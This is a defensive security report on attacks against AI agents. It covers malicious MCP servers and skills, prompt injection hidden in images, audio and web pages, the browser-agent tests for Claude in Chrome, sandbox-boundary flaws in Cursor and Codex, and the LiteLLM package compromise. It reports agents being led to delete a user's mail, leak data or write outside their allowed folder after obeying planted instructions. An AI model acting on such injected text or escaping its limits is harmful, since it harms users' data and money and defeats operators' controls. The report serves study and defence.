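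The package's fifteen clean versions covered only about two days, if two reported dates are right. The Hacker News (2025) dates the first upload to 15 September, and ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates version 1.0.16 to 17 September. Like the clean versions, the developer's identity was reassuring, since Koi found that the developer used a real name and had a GitHub profile full of legitimate projects.

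The package had 1,643 downloads, but that count probably includes clean versions and automated downloads, so it is a weak measure of the number of victims. According to The Stack, the developer deleted the package after Koi made contact, and Postmark said it had nothing to do with the package. Deleting it from npm didn't remove it from the machines where it was already installed, and users still had to replace any passwords or keys that had passed through their email.

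An agent using the malicious version sent the intended email to the correct recipient, and the server then added the copy. A record of the model's tool calls would therefore look normal. The extra recipient could appear in the email service's log, and Postmark told affected users to check their logs.

### Agent skills and the Ox Security survey

An agent skill is a set of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads when a task calls for them. Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* (2026) reports Noma Security's comparison of skills and MCP servers. A call to an MCP server leaves a record of the request and the response. A skill influences the model's reasoning, so when an agent deletes a file, it is hard to tell whether a line in a skill caused it. But most skills are static files that somebody has to update by hand, while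 an MCP server set to use the latest version can fetch new code every time the agent loads it.

Between July and October 2026, Ox Security looked for attacks in 542,207 open-source components from npm, PyPI (the Python equivalent), MCP servers and agent skills, and flagged the suspicious ones. The table gives the shares of MCP servers and agent skills that it flagged, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

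| Found in the component | Flagged MCP servers | Flagged agent skills |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection or tool poisoning | 22% | 26% |
| Code that runs on installation or import | 16% | 0% |

Both percentages are shares of the components Ox flagged, so they don't mean that 22% of all MCP servers contain an attack. Infosecurity Magazine doesn't say how many components Ox flagged, so readers can't calculate how common the attacks are overall. It also doesn't give the rule Ox used to flag them, and a broad rule would flag more harmless components and lower both percentages.

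Snyk, another security company, scanned 3,984 skills from the ClawHub marketplace, found critical security issues in 534 and confirmed that 76 were malicious. The malicious percentage depends heavily on which skills are counted in the total. The 76 were 1.9% of all the skills scanned, but 14% of those with critical issues, if all 76 were in that group.

Ox sells security, so it benefits when companies worry about their connectors, but its survey is still good evidence that attackers now publish hostile instructions as well as hostile code. A scanner built to find malicious code in software packages could miss a skill whose only dangerous part is a paragraph of English.

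### Permissions, approvals and pinned versions

No single defence covers all four MCP cases above. The table compares three common defences with CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind that stops outside text from determining an agent's actions.

| Defence | Poisoned description | Hostile GitHub issue | Flaw in mcp-remote | postmark-mcp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | Limit what the attacker can reach | Prevent the leak if the agent can open only one repository | Help only if mcp-remote itself has few rights | Little help, since the server must handle the emails |
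| Approval prompts | Help if they show the full arguments | Help if the user reads them | No help | No help |
| Pinned versions | Block later changes | No help | Can keep the flaw in place | Block the malicious update |
| CaMeL | Helps only if a policy blocks the transfer | Stops the agent from adding actions | No help | No help |

Narrow permissions are the most dependable of these because they work even when the attacker controls the model. Box, a file-storage company, recommends granting permissions to each connection separately, so that a new tool doesn't inherit everything the agent can do. The arguments a tool accepts are also a kind of permission. A refund tool that takes a bank account number can pay anyone, while one that takes only an order number can be built to pay only the card used for the order.

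How well approval prompts protect users depends on what the dialog shows and how often it appears. Cursor's dialog hid information the user needed. Ox found a different problem in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A hostile server asked to read a harmless file, and the user chose "always allow". The server then asked for a file of secrets and received it with no further prompt. Infosecurity Magazine's *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn* reports that Anthropic said the setting works as documented and that the model's own detection of malicious content is not a security boundary. Ox tested Haiku 3.5, an old model, but a newer one would not bring back a prompt that the user had turned off.

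Pinning means recording the exact version of a tool, usually with a hash (a short code calculated from its contents), and refusing any change until someone has reviewed it. Invariant recommends pinning as a defense against servers that change their descriptions after approval. It would also have protected anyone who had pinned a clean version of postmark-mcp.

The Ox survey suggests that such cases are a minority. Ox found that 82%, apparently of malicious MCP servers only, were already malicious in the first version it observed. Pinning that version preserves the attack. Some of these servers may have had clean versions before Ox started looking. Ox also found that 67% of MCP servers ran on machines controlled by their publishers. A user can pin the description of a tool on such a server, but the publisher can still change the code behind it.

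Even the owner of a remote server can change. In an earlier survey, Ox checked 5,095 server names and found that over 2% no longer led to a server, and some of those were for sale. A buyer could set up a hostile server under the old name and wait for agents still configured to use it.

Pinning blocks fixes as well as attacks. A company that pinned mcp-remote at version 0.1.15 and forgot about it would still have the flaw. Someone has to review updates regularly, and a small company may find it easier to use fewer servers.

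### How CaMeL separates plans from data

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, accepts that a model may obey hostile text and keeps that text away from the model that makes decisions. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how data moves through it:

1. A planning model reads the user's request and writes a short program that lists the tool calls and the order in which they happen. It sees no emails, web pages or other tool results.
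2. An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools. It stores each result as a variable, which the planning model can't read.
3. If the program needs information from free text, the interpreter passes the text to a quarantined model. This model has no tools and returns a value in a fixed format, such as an email address.
4. The interpreter labels each value with where it came from and who may read it.
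5. Before each tool call, a policy checks the arguments and their labels, and allows or refuses the call.

Suppose a user asks the agent to find Bob's address in a set of messages and send him the time of a meeting. A hostile message can't add a step that forwards the user's files, because the planning model wrote the program without seeing the messages. The message could still cause the quarantined model to return the attacker's address as Bob's. A policy that blocks recipients from untrusted sources prevents this.

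Such policies can also block legitimate actions. The address came from a message, so it is labeled untrusted even when it really is Bob's. Labels also spread through calculations. If the retailer multiplies a trusted price by a damage percentage taken from a customer's email, the refund is labeled untrusted too.

Researchers with competing designs have measured CaMeL's drawbacks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) ran CaMeL on 16 banking tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests agents under prompt injection, and repeated each task three times. *SecureClaw* (2026) used all 97 of the benchmark's tasks.

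| Test of CaMeL | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| *The LLMbda Calculus*, GPT-5.2, no policies | 32 of 48 (67%) | 1 of 240 |
| *The LLMbda Calculus*, GPT-5.2, policies on | 18 of 48 (38%) | 0 of 231 |
| *The LLMbda Calculus*, MiMo-v2.5, no policies | 34 of 48 (71%) | 4 of 382 |
| *The LLMbda Calculus*, MiMo-v2.5, policies on | 18 of 48 (38%) | 0 of 357 |
| *SecureClaw* | 29 of 97 (30%) | 0 of 629 |

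CaMeL was very secure in every test, but with its policies on it failed most of the banking tasks. The policies lowered the share of tasks completed by about 30 percentage points and stopped only the few attacks that still succeeded without them. The size of this drop is quite uncertain because there were just 16 different tasks. The benchmark may also contain few attacks of the kind the policies are meant to stop.

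Both sets of researchers compared CaMeL with their own systems, which completed more tasks. *SecureClaw* also had to adapt CaMeL's code to run the test, which may have lowered CaMeL's score. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, report that CaMeL completed 67% of tasks in its original evaluation. The results depend heavily on the model, the policies and how well the tools are documented, so operators would need to test CaMeL on their own tasks.

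CaMeL seems to reduce task completion less for stronger models. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested five models in small groups of agents, with CaMeL in each agent and no policies. The average attack success rate fell from 12.9% to 0.2%. On a separate set of 112 professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The tasks are harder with CaMeL partly because the planning model has to write code to handle a tool's output before seeing any of it. CaMeL did reasonably well only after the researchers added a description of each tool's output format.

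GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks even without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating this result as proof of immunity, because the benchmark's attacks are fixed and a real attacker would adapt. With CaMeL, an operator doesn't have to rely on the model to recognise new attacks.

CaMeL relies on the user's request and the tool descriptions being trustworthy. A poisoned description would reach the planning model directly, so operators still have to check the tools they install. Tallam and Miller point out that information can also leak indirectly. If a program repeats a harmless web request once for each item in a secret list, anyone who can see the requests learns the length of the list. Outside text can also determine which branch of a program runs if the branch condition depends on that text.

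*The LLMbda Calculus* describes a way to recover some of the lost usefulness by letting a program treat an untrusted value as trusted if the value must come from a short list. An attacker who controls a choice among n options can pass on at most log₂ n bits. If there are four permitted reasons for a refund, the limit is two bits, enough to select the wrong reason but not to insert a bank account number.

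### One refund request

A customer tells the retailer's assistant that her £180 bench arrived with a cracked leg and asks for a refund. The assistant looks up her order and searches past cases for similar damage. One of those cases contains an email sent a month earlier by an attacker, who claimed that refunds for this bench now had to go through a new bank account and gave the account number.

In the version without limits, the refund tool accepts an order number, an amount and a bank account. The assistant copies the account number from the old email, and the refund system pays the attacker £180. The log looks normal because a real customer had asked for a refund on a real order. The retailer finds out when the customer asks where her money is. By then, the same email may have redirected other refunds, and the attacker could have asked for larger amounts.

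In the limited version, the tool accepts only an order number and one of four reasons. The refund system checks that the order belongs to the logged-in customer and has not already been refunded. It takes the amount from the order and pays the original card. The model has no way to enter the attacker's account number, even if the email deceives it completely.

The retailer also asks an employee to approve refunds above £100. If it handles 40 refunds a week and six are above the limit, the employee can review all six carefully. The approval dialog should show the order, the amount, the card and the customer's complaint. This check mainly helps catch customers who invent damage, since the refund system already controls where the money goes.

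With CaMeL, the planning model would write its program before the assistant opened any past cases, so the old email couldn't add a step that sends customer records to the attacker. But the email might still cause the quarantined model to report wrongly that the damage isn't covered, and an honest customer would lose her refund. The retailer can avoid this by taking the rules only from the returns page that its staff wrote. CaMeLoT, which extends CaMeL, could also check the program before it runs and reject it if it might issue a refund before looking up the order.

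CaMeL treats the user's requests as trusted, which is a problem for this retailer because its users are the public. A dishonest customer could ask for a refund on somebody else's order, and the planning model would treat that as a legitimate request. The ownership check in the refund system stops this. For refunds, the narrow tool therefore provides most of the protection and costs much less than CaMeL. CaMeL is more attractive for tools that are harder to narrow, such as one that writes emails to suppliers.

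None of these limits would help if the refund connector were malicious, as postmark-mcp was. The retailer should run the connector itself if it can. It should also check the payments on its bank statement against its list of approved refunds every day, using a program that the connector can't change.

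## Images, audio and screens

Customers who report a cracked bench usually have a photograph of it, and the retailer now lets its assistant view these photographs. A photograph can also contain instructions, which a filter that checks only the customer's typed message will miss.

### How pictures and sound reach the model

A common design cuts the picture into small squares, often 14 pixels wide. A separate neural network, called an encoder, turns each square into a vector. Another layer converts these vectors into the form the language model uses for words, and the model processes them together with the text as one sequence. With 14-pixel squares, a picture of 448 by 448 pixels gives 32 × 32 = 1,024 vectors, although many models merge some of them to save space.

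A picture takes up part of the model's context window, alongside the developer's instructions. The software never turns the picture into text that a word filter could search, but the model can often read a sentence in the picture as easily as a typed one.

Sound works in a similar way. Software turns the recording into a chart of how strong each pitch is at each moment, and an encoder converts short slices of the chart into vectors. Some products instead transcribe speech first and give the model only the transcript. A text filter can then check the transcript, but it still comes from an untrusted source.

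### Hiding an instruction in a file

The easiest method is to write the instruction in the picture. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the model, only how to get the picture to it. In October 2023, soon after ChatGPT gained image input, Riley Goodside posted what looked like a blank white square. It contained instructions in off-white text not to describe the text and to mention a sale at a cosmetics shop, and the model followed them. Text-recognition software can extract such writing for an ordinary filter to check, if it can detect faint letters.

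An attacker can also change the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. This uses the same kind of gradient search as the gibberish suffixes. If x is the picture, δ the change and z the text the attacker wants the model to produce, the search is to

choose δ to maximise log Pr(z | x + δ), with no pixel value changing by more than ε.

Inputs that make a model misbehave are easier to search for among images than among text, because a program can change pixels in tiny steps but can't do that with words. The attacker needs the model's weights, or those of an open model similar enough that the same image works on both. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues used such images to make open models produce harmful text, at a time when automated text attacks often failed. Dong and colleagues tuned images on several open models, and these also caused errors in Google's Bard, whose weights they didn't have,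 though causing any error is much easier than causing a chosen action.

Some hidden content appears only when the application converts the file. Applications often shrink large photographs before passing them to a model. If the software reduces a picture from 4,000 × 3,000 pixels to 1,000 × 750 by keeping every fourth pixel in each direction, it keeps one pixel in 16. An attacker can spell out an instruction in those pixels and use the rest to make the full-size picture look normal. Most software blends neighbouring pixels instead, which makes the attack harder but still possible. The attacker has to know or guess the resizing method and the final size, but doesn't need access to the model. In August 2025, the security company Trail of Bits used this attack to hide instructions from users of several Google products, including Gemini's command-line tool.

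All of these methods have counterparts in audio. A caller can speak an instruction in a voicemail. In 2018, Carlini and Wagner made small changes to recordings so that DeepSpeech, an open transcription program, heard phrases they had chosen. They needed the program's weights, and the altered recordings stopped working when played through a speaker. Converting a recording can also make a hidden sound audible. People can't hear a 30 kHz tone, but if software reduces a recording from 96,000 samples a second to 16,000 by keeping every sixth sample, the tone becomes an easily heard 2 kHz tone. Good conversion software prevents this by filtering out high frequencies first.

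### A seller's photograph and a shopping agent

These attacks matter more when the model can act on what it sees. In *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, Wu, Shah and colleagues (2024) tested agents on a shopping site, a classified-ads site and a forum. They wrote 200 tasks in which the attacker was an ordinary user of the site, such as a seller, who could edit only their own listing. In the image tests, the seller could alter one photograph, which filled less than 5% of the page, and could change each pixel value by at most 16 steps on a 256-step scale. The seller might want the agent to add the item to the shopper's cart or report a false price.

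Wu and colleagues attacked an agent built on GPT-4V that also received captions of its pictures from a small open-weight model. They used the captioner's weights to tune a photograph so that its caption would contain the attacker's text. The attack succeeded in up to 67% of tasks. When the agent used GPT-4o instead, 92% of the captions contained the attacker's text, but the attack succeeded only 31% of the time. Wu and colleagues guess that OpenAI had trained GPT-4o to prioritize instructions by source.

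The attack was much weaker when every part of the agent was closed and the team had to tune the photograph against four versions of CLIP, an open model that matches pictures with descriptions. It redirected 19% of tasks when GPT-4o wrote the captions and 10% when the agent used no captions. In a simulated test, the success rate ranged from 13% for a small picture with text describing it to 55% for a larger picture without such text. Agents that work on phone screens, where one picture can fill much of the view, may therefore be more exposed. Ferrag and colleagues cite a study of phone agents in which attacks through the agent's surroundings succeeded up to 93% of the time, though these attacks did not necessarily use pictures.

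Plain text in the seller's description redirected the GPT-4o agent in 40% of tasks, more often than any altered photograph did. For an attacker, the advantage of altering a photograph is that a moderator is unlikely to notice the change.

Each task started on the page with the hostile listing, so all of these rates apply only to agents that have already encountered the attack. The team also chose tasks that an agent could complete when not under attack. GPT-4V and GPT-4o are now old models, so the study is better evidence of how attacks move through an agent than of how often they would succeed in 2026.

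### When a second check helps the attacker

Developers often add steps that make an agent reconsider its work. Wu and colleagues tested two of them on the GPT-4o agent with the open captioner. An evaluator reviews a finished attempt and can have the agent try once more with written feedback. A value function scores several possible actions so the agent can pick the best. The attack succeeded 31% of the time when the agent used neither step.

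| Added step | Hostile caption reaches only the acting model | Reaches both | Reaches only the added step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | 25% | 36% | 8% |
| Value function | 26% | 38% | 8% |

Both steps helped when they had a clean caption. When they read the same hostile caption as the agent, the agent became easier to attack than it was without them. The deceived evaluator accepted more of the attacker's results and rejected some honest attempts, with feedback that steered the second try towards the attacker's goal. If each figure covers all 200 tasks, the rise from 31% to 38% is about 14 tasks, so its exact size is uncertain. But a second model is clearly a poor safeguard if it relies on the same hostile caption.

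Telling the agent to trust the pictures over the text did not help. Having GPT-4o paraphrase the untrusted text lowered the attack success rate only to 27.5%. The best defence was to have GPT-4o describe each picture separately and replace any caption that disagreed, which stopped nearly all of these attacks. This requires many extra GPT-4o calls, since 70% of the pages had more than ten pictures. An attacker who expected this defence could also target GPT-4o's descriptions with the CLIP method. Wu and colleagues estimate that this could succeed in up to 38% of tasks.

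### Agents inside a logged-in browser

A browser agent reads pages as screenshots, text or both, and it clicks and types. It often works in the user's own browser, which is already logged in to email, shops and company systems. ThaiCERT's *Chrome Extension "Claude" Poses Security Risks* (2026) relays a warning from the security company Zenity Labs that this gives Anthropic's extension continuing access to services such as Google Drive and Slack under the user's identity.

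Browsers normally prevent code on one website from reading data on another. An agent can bypass this separation by reading a hostile page in one tab and then opening the user's email in another. Suppose an agent can use five sites, and each has text from strangers, private data and a way to send messages. By the earlier formula, there are 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 theft paths. Limiting the agent to two of those sites reduces the number to 2 × 2 × 2 = 8.

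In *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, Willison (2025) repeated his prediction that nobody could build this kind of browser extension safely. Anthropic announced its own version as a small pilot the same day and has since published several rounds of test results.

### Anthropic's measurements

BGR's *Anthropic Just Launched A Claude Agent For The Chrome Browser* reports the pilot's results from August 2025. In one test, an email that called for "mailbox hygiene" made Claude delete the user's messages without asking. Across 123 test cases, safeguards halved the attacks' success rate. They also reduced it from 35.7% to zero on a separate set of browser-specific attacks.

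Anthropic's November 2025 test used an automated attacker that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each test environment. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* (August 2026) reports a test that used stronger attacks from professional testers.

| Test | Model | Without added safeguards | With added safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Pilot version | 23.6% | 11.2% |
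| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| August 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 17.6% | 16.7% |
| August 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 3.8% | 0% |

The two rows for Opus 4.5 are the most informative. Its safeguards stopped most attacks in the November test, but the best safeguards available that month did almost nothing against the newer attacks. Anthropic changed the model's thinking setting and its grading method between the tests, so the rows aren't strictly comparable, but those changes are unlikely to explain such a large difference. The safeguards were probably much better at recognising familiar attacks than new ones.

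Opus 5's score of zero could have the same weakness. The model had newer safeguards, including a classifier that checks each action against the user's request. But according to @IT's *Claudeがブラウザを自律操作する「Claude in Chrome」一般提供 プロンプトインジェクションをどう防ぐ？* (2026), the testers wrote their attacks against the earlier Opus 4.7. Anthropic also trains new models on attacks that beat current ones, so Opus 5 may have seen similar attacks in training. The test had 129 scenarios with ten attempts each. Even if all 1,290 attempts had reached the model and been independent, a result of zero would be compatible with a true success rate of 0.2%. With the same safeguards, 0.3% of attacks succeeded against another new model, Claude Fable 5.

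A low success rate per attempt also protects less when an attacker can keep trying, for example by publishing many pages. At 1.4%, an attacker with 100 independent attempts would have a 76% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.986¹⁰⁰). Real attempts aren't independent, because some tasks are much easier to attack than others.

These percentages don't separate image attacks from text attacks, although Anthropic's classifiers are also meant to detect manipulated images. During the pilot, Anthropic acknowledged that internal tests can't reproduce the full variety of what people do and encounter online (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

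### Forged clicks in Claude for Chrome

An attacker doesn't always have to deceive the model. In July 2026, the security company Manifold Security reported that another browser extension could start tasks in Anthropic's extension, then called Claude for Chrome. Users could start nine preset tasks by clicking a button on claude.ai, and some of these tasks read the user's Gmail, calendar or latest Google document. Browsers record whether a click came from a person or a script, but Anthropic's extension didn't check, so a script from another extension could forge the click.

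To do this, a hostile extension must be able to run scripts on claude.ai (The Hacker News, 2026), so Constantin slightly overstates the danger in writing that any installed extension could. The extension also couldn't write its own instructions, because Anthropic had introduced the fixed list of tasks in May, after the security company LayerX found ClaudeBleed, an earlier flaw that let other extensions send Claude any instruction.

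In the default mode, the user still had to approve the forged task. If "Act without asking" was on, the task ran immediately. Manifold rated the severity 7.7 out of 10 in the default mode and 9.6 with approvals off. Manifold also found that the extension skipped all permission checks if its side panel's web address contained a certain setting. Only the extension could create that address, so an attacker would need another flaw to exploit it.

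Manifold reported both problems on 21 May, and Anthropic acknowledged them the next day. Anthropic then closed the forged-click report because its existing report on ClaudeBleed already covered the underlying problem. It said the ClaudeBleed report would stay open until there was a complete fix. It treated the side-panel problem as informational, since the extension set the address only for tasks the user had told it to run unattended. The Hacker News examined version 1.0.80 itself, eight releases after Manifold's report, and confirmed that both problems were still there. Anthropic had made no public response by 14 July. Punto Informatico's *Claude per Chrome consente di eseguire azioni pericolose* reports that version 1.0.81 came out on 16 July, but that it was unclear whether this release fixed the flaw.

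Anthropic's reasoning about the side panel is defensible, but its handling of the forged clicks is less so, because Manifold had suggested a one-line fix. The problem became more important in August, when Anthropic began letting Claude approve its own actions if a classifier matched them to the user's request. If a script can still forge the click, the classifier may not help, because the forged task would look like the user's request.

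Weizman later reported in *ThisBash Escape* that a hostile browser extension able to control claude.ai could use a feature called Dispatch to run code through Claude's desktop application, even on a different computer signed in to the same account. Anthropic is retiring Dispatch, but Weizman says other Claude features also let the web direct an agent on the user's machine.

### Are these attacks common?

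Multimodal attacks are probably still rare outside research. The best-known examples come from researchers and from developers' own tests, which show what is possible but not how often criminals do it. Criminals can also use ordinary text, which is easier. In Wu and colleagues' tests, a sentence in a product description, which takes minutes to write, worked better than a carefully tuned photograph. Visible text in pictures is the most likely exception, since it takes no more skill than typing.

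Some attacks may go unnoticed. An investigator with only the text of a conversation won't find an instruction that was in a photograph. Even with the original photograph, they may miss text that appeared only after resizing. TechRadar's *'The bypass is still six lines of JavaScript'* (2026) adds that misuse of a browser agent can look like normal browsing.

### The retailer's photographs and supplier websites

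The retailer can make hidden text in photographs easier to find by resizing the photographs itself and saving the exact files it sends to the model. Refund reviewers should look at those files, and text-recognition software should scan them. Compressing the files again may destroy some finely tuned changes, but an attacker who expects this can search for changes that survive compression.

It is safer to limit what the assistant can do with a photograph. As in CaMeL, a separate model with no tools can look at the picture and choose from a short list, such as "cracked", "scratched", "part missing" or "can't tell". An attack in the picture can then cause only a wrong choice. Voice messages can go through the same kind of model.

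The retailer also wants an agent to order spare parts from a supplier whose website has no connector. The table shows how the retailer could limit the damage if a page deceives the agent.

| Control | How the retailer would use it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Separate browser profile | Log in only to the supplier's site, and install no other extensions | Misuse of the supplier account |
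| Site limits | Allow only the supplier's domain | Hostile text on that domain |
| Confirmation before payment | Show an employee the items, total and delivery address | An employee who approves without reading |

Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* recommends a separate profile without access to sensitive accounts. It also warns that Claude's screenshots capture whatever is visible in the tabs it is using and become part of the conversation. A profile without other extensions also removes the usual way to forge a click. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks, now has its own browser, which can't access the tabs, bookmarks or passwords in the user's main one. Punto Informatico's *Claude Cowork ha un browser dedicato su desktop* reports that this browser has the same prompt injection risk, so it still needs the other controls.

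Diario TI's *Anthropic abre Claude in Chrome a todos sus planes pagos* (2026) reports that Anthropic advises companies to start with a short list of permitted sites and expand it gradually. The retailer needs only one site. The payment confirmation should appear outside the web page, where a hostile page can't imitate or cover it. A payment card with a low limit would cap the loss if an employee approved a bad order.

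None of this would stop a customer from sending a perfectly ordinary photograph of somebody else's broken bench.

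## Code execution, containers and installed packages

The retailer's staff want to know which products draw the most complaints, and whether one supplier's benches crack more often than another's. The assistant can answer by writing a short Python program, running it on the complaint files and reading the output. Unlike the refund tool, which could do only what its developer had built into it, a program can do anything the account running it has permission to do.

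### What a command can reach

A program runs with the rights of the account that starts it, so it can read that account's files and its environment variables, which are named settings that one program passes to the next. Developers often put passwords and keys in environment variables to keep them out of the source code, so any program the agent runs may be able to read them and use them on other systems. It can also connect to any address the network allows, including internal machines that outsiders can't reach. If it has administrator rights or exploits a flaw in the operating system, it can take over the host, the computer on which everything else runs.

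Code execution with excess privilege is one of the oldest classes of vulnerability. Attackers traditionally needed a bug to get their code to run. An agent with a command line runs code by design, so an attacker may need only text that gets the model to run theirs. In an example from Dehghantanha, a user asks a coding assistant to find a popular project and set it up, and the assistant follows an instruction in the project's introductory file to download and run another program. Ordinary bugs still matter. Dehghantanha cites a study that found 19 code-execution flaws across 11 agent frameworks.

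### Processes, containers and virtual machines

An operator can limit the damage by isolating the code. The main ways to do this differ in how much of the host's kernel they share. The kernel is the core of the operating system and controls what each program may read, write or connect to.

| Layer | What it protects | What it costs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process permissions | Files that belong to other accounts | Almost nothing to run; some care to set up | Everything the account can read; flaws in the kernel |
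| Container | The host's other files and programs | A little memory; work to keep images up to date | Flaws in the shared kernel; anything placed inside the container |
| Virtual machine | The host's kernel as well, since the code gets its own | More memory; usually a slower start | Flaws in the software that runs virtual machines; anything placed inside |

All the containers on a host use the same kernel, so code that exploits a kernel flaw may escape from one container and reach the others. Code in a virtual machine has to break its own kernel and then the software underneath, which is usually much harder. Virtual machines used to start too slowly for short tasks, but Amazon's engineers reported in 2020 that Firecracker, their system for small virtual machines, could start one in about an eighth of a second.

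None of these layers protects what the operator puts inside them. An attacker who runs code in a virtual machine can steal a refund token stored there as easily as one stored on an ordinary laptop. Developers often mount their home folder in a container for convenience, which also gives the code access to any keys stored in that folder. Network access is a separate setting, and containers can usually connect to the whole internet unless someone turns that off.

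### A command list in Cursor and a folder limit in Codex

Coding agents often run on a developer's own computer, where they have broad access. Approving every command is tedious, so vendors let some commands run automatically within limits. Two published flaws caused such limits to fail.

Cursor let users write an allowlist of commands that its agent could run without asking. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-22708 Detail*, a January 2026 entry in the US government's vulnerability database, Cursor did not apply the list to certain shell built-ins, which are commands that are part of the shell itself. Some of these can change environment variables, which affect how many programs behave. An attacker could use prompt injection to change these variables so that an approved command did something the user did not expect.

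Cursor's designers had assumed they could tell whether a command was safe from its name. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* gives the example of "git branch", a routine command for managing versions of code, and argues that Cursor's allowlist made the attack easier by approving the commands the attacker needed. The list did make those commands easier to exploit, but running every command automatically without one would have been worse. Cursor fixed the flaw in version 2.3.

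The sandbox in OpenAI's Codex CLI was supposed to let the agent write only inside the folder where the user started the session. OSV's *CVE-2025-59532* (2025) explains that versions 0.2.0 to 0.38.0 could instead set this boundary using a working folder chosen by the model. A model under an attacker's influence could therefore move the boundary by naming another folder. Version 0.39.0 sets the boundary using the session's starting folder, which the model can't change.

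The sandbox still blocked network access, so an attacker could not use the flaw to send files out directly. But the attacker could change files elsewhere on the computer, and these can do harm later if a program outside the sandbox runs them.

Codex had another boundary flaw a month earlier. OSV's *CVE-2025-55345* (2025) describes how Codex followed symbolic links, which are folder entries that point to files elsewhere. A hostile project could include links that made Codex overwrite files outside the permitted folder.

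Anyone reviewing a coding agent should check who can change the setting for each limit. If the model or the project's author can change it, the limit won't hold against an attacker who controls either one. An operator can also test the boundary harmlessly by having the agent try to create an empty file outside its folder. The operating system should block the attempt even if the model goes along with the request.

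### Flaws in container software and model servers

Isolation also depends on the software that sets it up. NVIDIA's Container Toolkit lets containers use the host's graphics processors, which most model servers need. In July 2025, NVIDIA published an advisory for CVE-2025-23266, a flaw in the steps the toolkit runs as a container starts. An attacker could use it to run code with elevated permissions, and NVIDIA rated its severity 9.0 out of 10. Version 1.17.8 fixed it. In November, the maintainers of runc, which starts containers for Docker and many other systems, fixed three flaws that could let code escape a container.

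These flaws mainly endanger operators who start containers prepared by strangers. A model that writes Python inside a running container usually has no control over how that container was started. That changes if the operator lets the agent build and start containers itself, which coding agents often try to do to test their work. An agent with that permission needs to run inside a virtual machine.

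Attackers can also run code on model servers by exploiting unsafe deserialisation. Serialisation converts a program's data into a format for storage or transmission, and deserialisation converts it back. Python's built-in pickle format can include instructions that run when a program loads the data, so loading a pickle from an untrusted source can run an attacker's code.

vLLM, a popular program for serving open models, used pickle for messages between parts of the same installation when operators turned on an optional feature called Mooncake. Its developers had assumed that only those parts would send messages. But the software listened on every network connection the machine had and did not check who was sending. Anyone who could reach it could run code on the server without involving the model. The project's advisory for CVE-2025-32444, from April 2025, gave the flaw the maximum score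 of 10, and version 0.8.5 fixed it. Installations without Mooncake were not vulnerable.

Owners of self-hosted models should therefore keep internal ports off the public internet and put a password on the endpoint. They can also choose model files in the safetensors format, which holds only numbers and labels, over pickle files. The retailer rents its model, so its provider has to deal with these flaws.

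### From a security scanner to LiteLLM

If an operator installs an attacker's code, the attacker doesn't need to deceive a model or break a sandbox. LiteLLM is a package that gives software a single way to call models from many providers. In March 2026, somebody published two malicious versions of it on PyPI, the Python package registry.

The attack began with Trivy, an open-source security scanner maintained by Aqua Security. The company's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) dates the first theft to late February, when attackers exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's build automation and took a privileged token. The Trivy team replaced its credentials on 1 March but missed some. On 19 March, an attacker used credentials that still worked to publish a malicious version of Trivy.

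The attacker also redirected 76 of the 77 version tags for Trivy's GitHub add-on. A tag is a label, such as "0.34.0", that build systems use to fetch a particular version. A project's owner can point it at different code, so users who had chosen one of the redirected tags, thinking the code would stay the same, still received the malware. The malware ran first and the normal scan followed, so the results gave users little reason to be suspicious.

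LiteLLM used Trivy, a scanner, to check its own code. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) gives the company's understanding of what went wrong. LiteLLM had not pinned Trivy to an exact version. Every step of its build process shared one environment, which held long-lived credentials for publishing releases. The compromised scanner could read them all, although a scanner does not need a publishing token to check code.

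On 24 March, the attacker used the stolen token to upload versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 directly to PyPI. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) confirms that the source code on GitHub was clean, so reviewing it would not have revealed the malware. Both versions searched for environment variables, login keys, cloud credentials and database passwords, encrypted what they found and sent it to a server outside LiteLLM's control. The malware in 1.82.7 ran only if a program loaded LiteLLM's proxy component, while the malware in 1.82.8 ran whenever Python started.

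Malware in the LiteLLM package on PyPI was discovered in March 2026 because a bug made it keep starting new copies of itself until a computer at the research company FutureSearch crashed. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) traces the infected package to an MCP plugin running inside Cursor, which depended on LiteLLM and had installed it. When users discussed the attack on GitHub, hundreds of bots posted spam in the discussion, and someone using the project owner's account closed it.

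### How many people installed it

Press accounts usually give three hours and nearly 47,000 downloads, but those figures come from different measurements.

| Source | Time online | Downloads of the malicious versions |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | About 40 minutes | Not given |
| FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* | 46 minutes | 46,996 |
| PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) | 2 hours 32 minutes | Over 119,000 |
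| NHS Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise* | 2 hours 59 minutes | Not given |

PyPI runs the registry and performed the quarantine, so its figures deserve the most weight. It received the first report 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload, when FutureSearch's 46-minute period had already ended, so FutureSearch's count probably covers only the first part of the attack. LiteLLM estimated 40 minutes but told users to check anything they had installed over a period of more than five hours.

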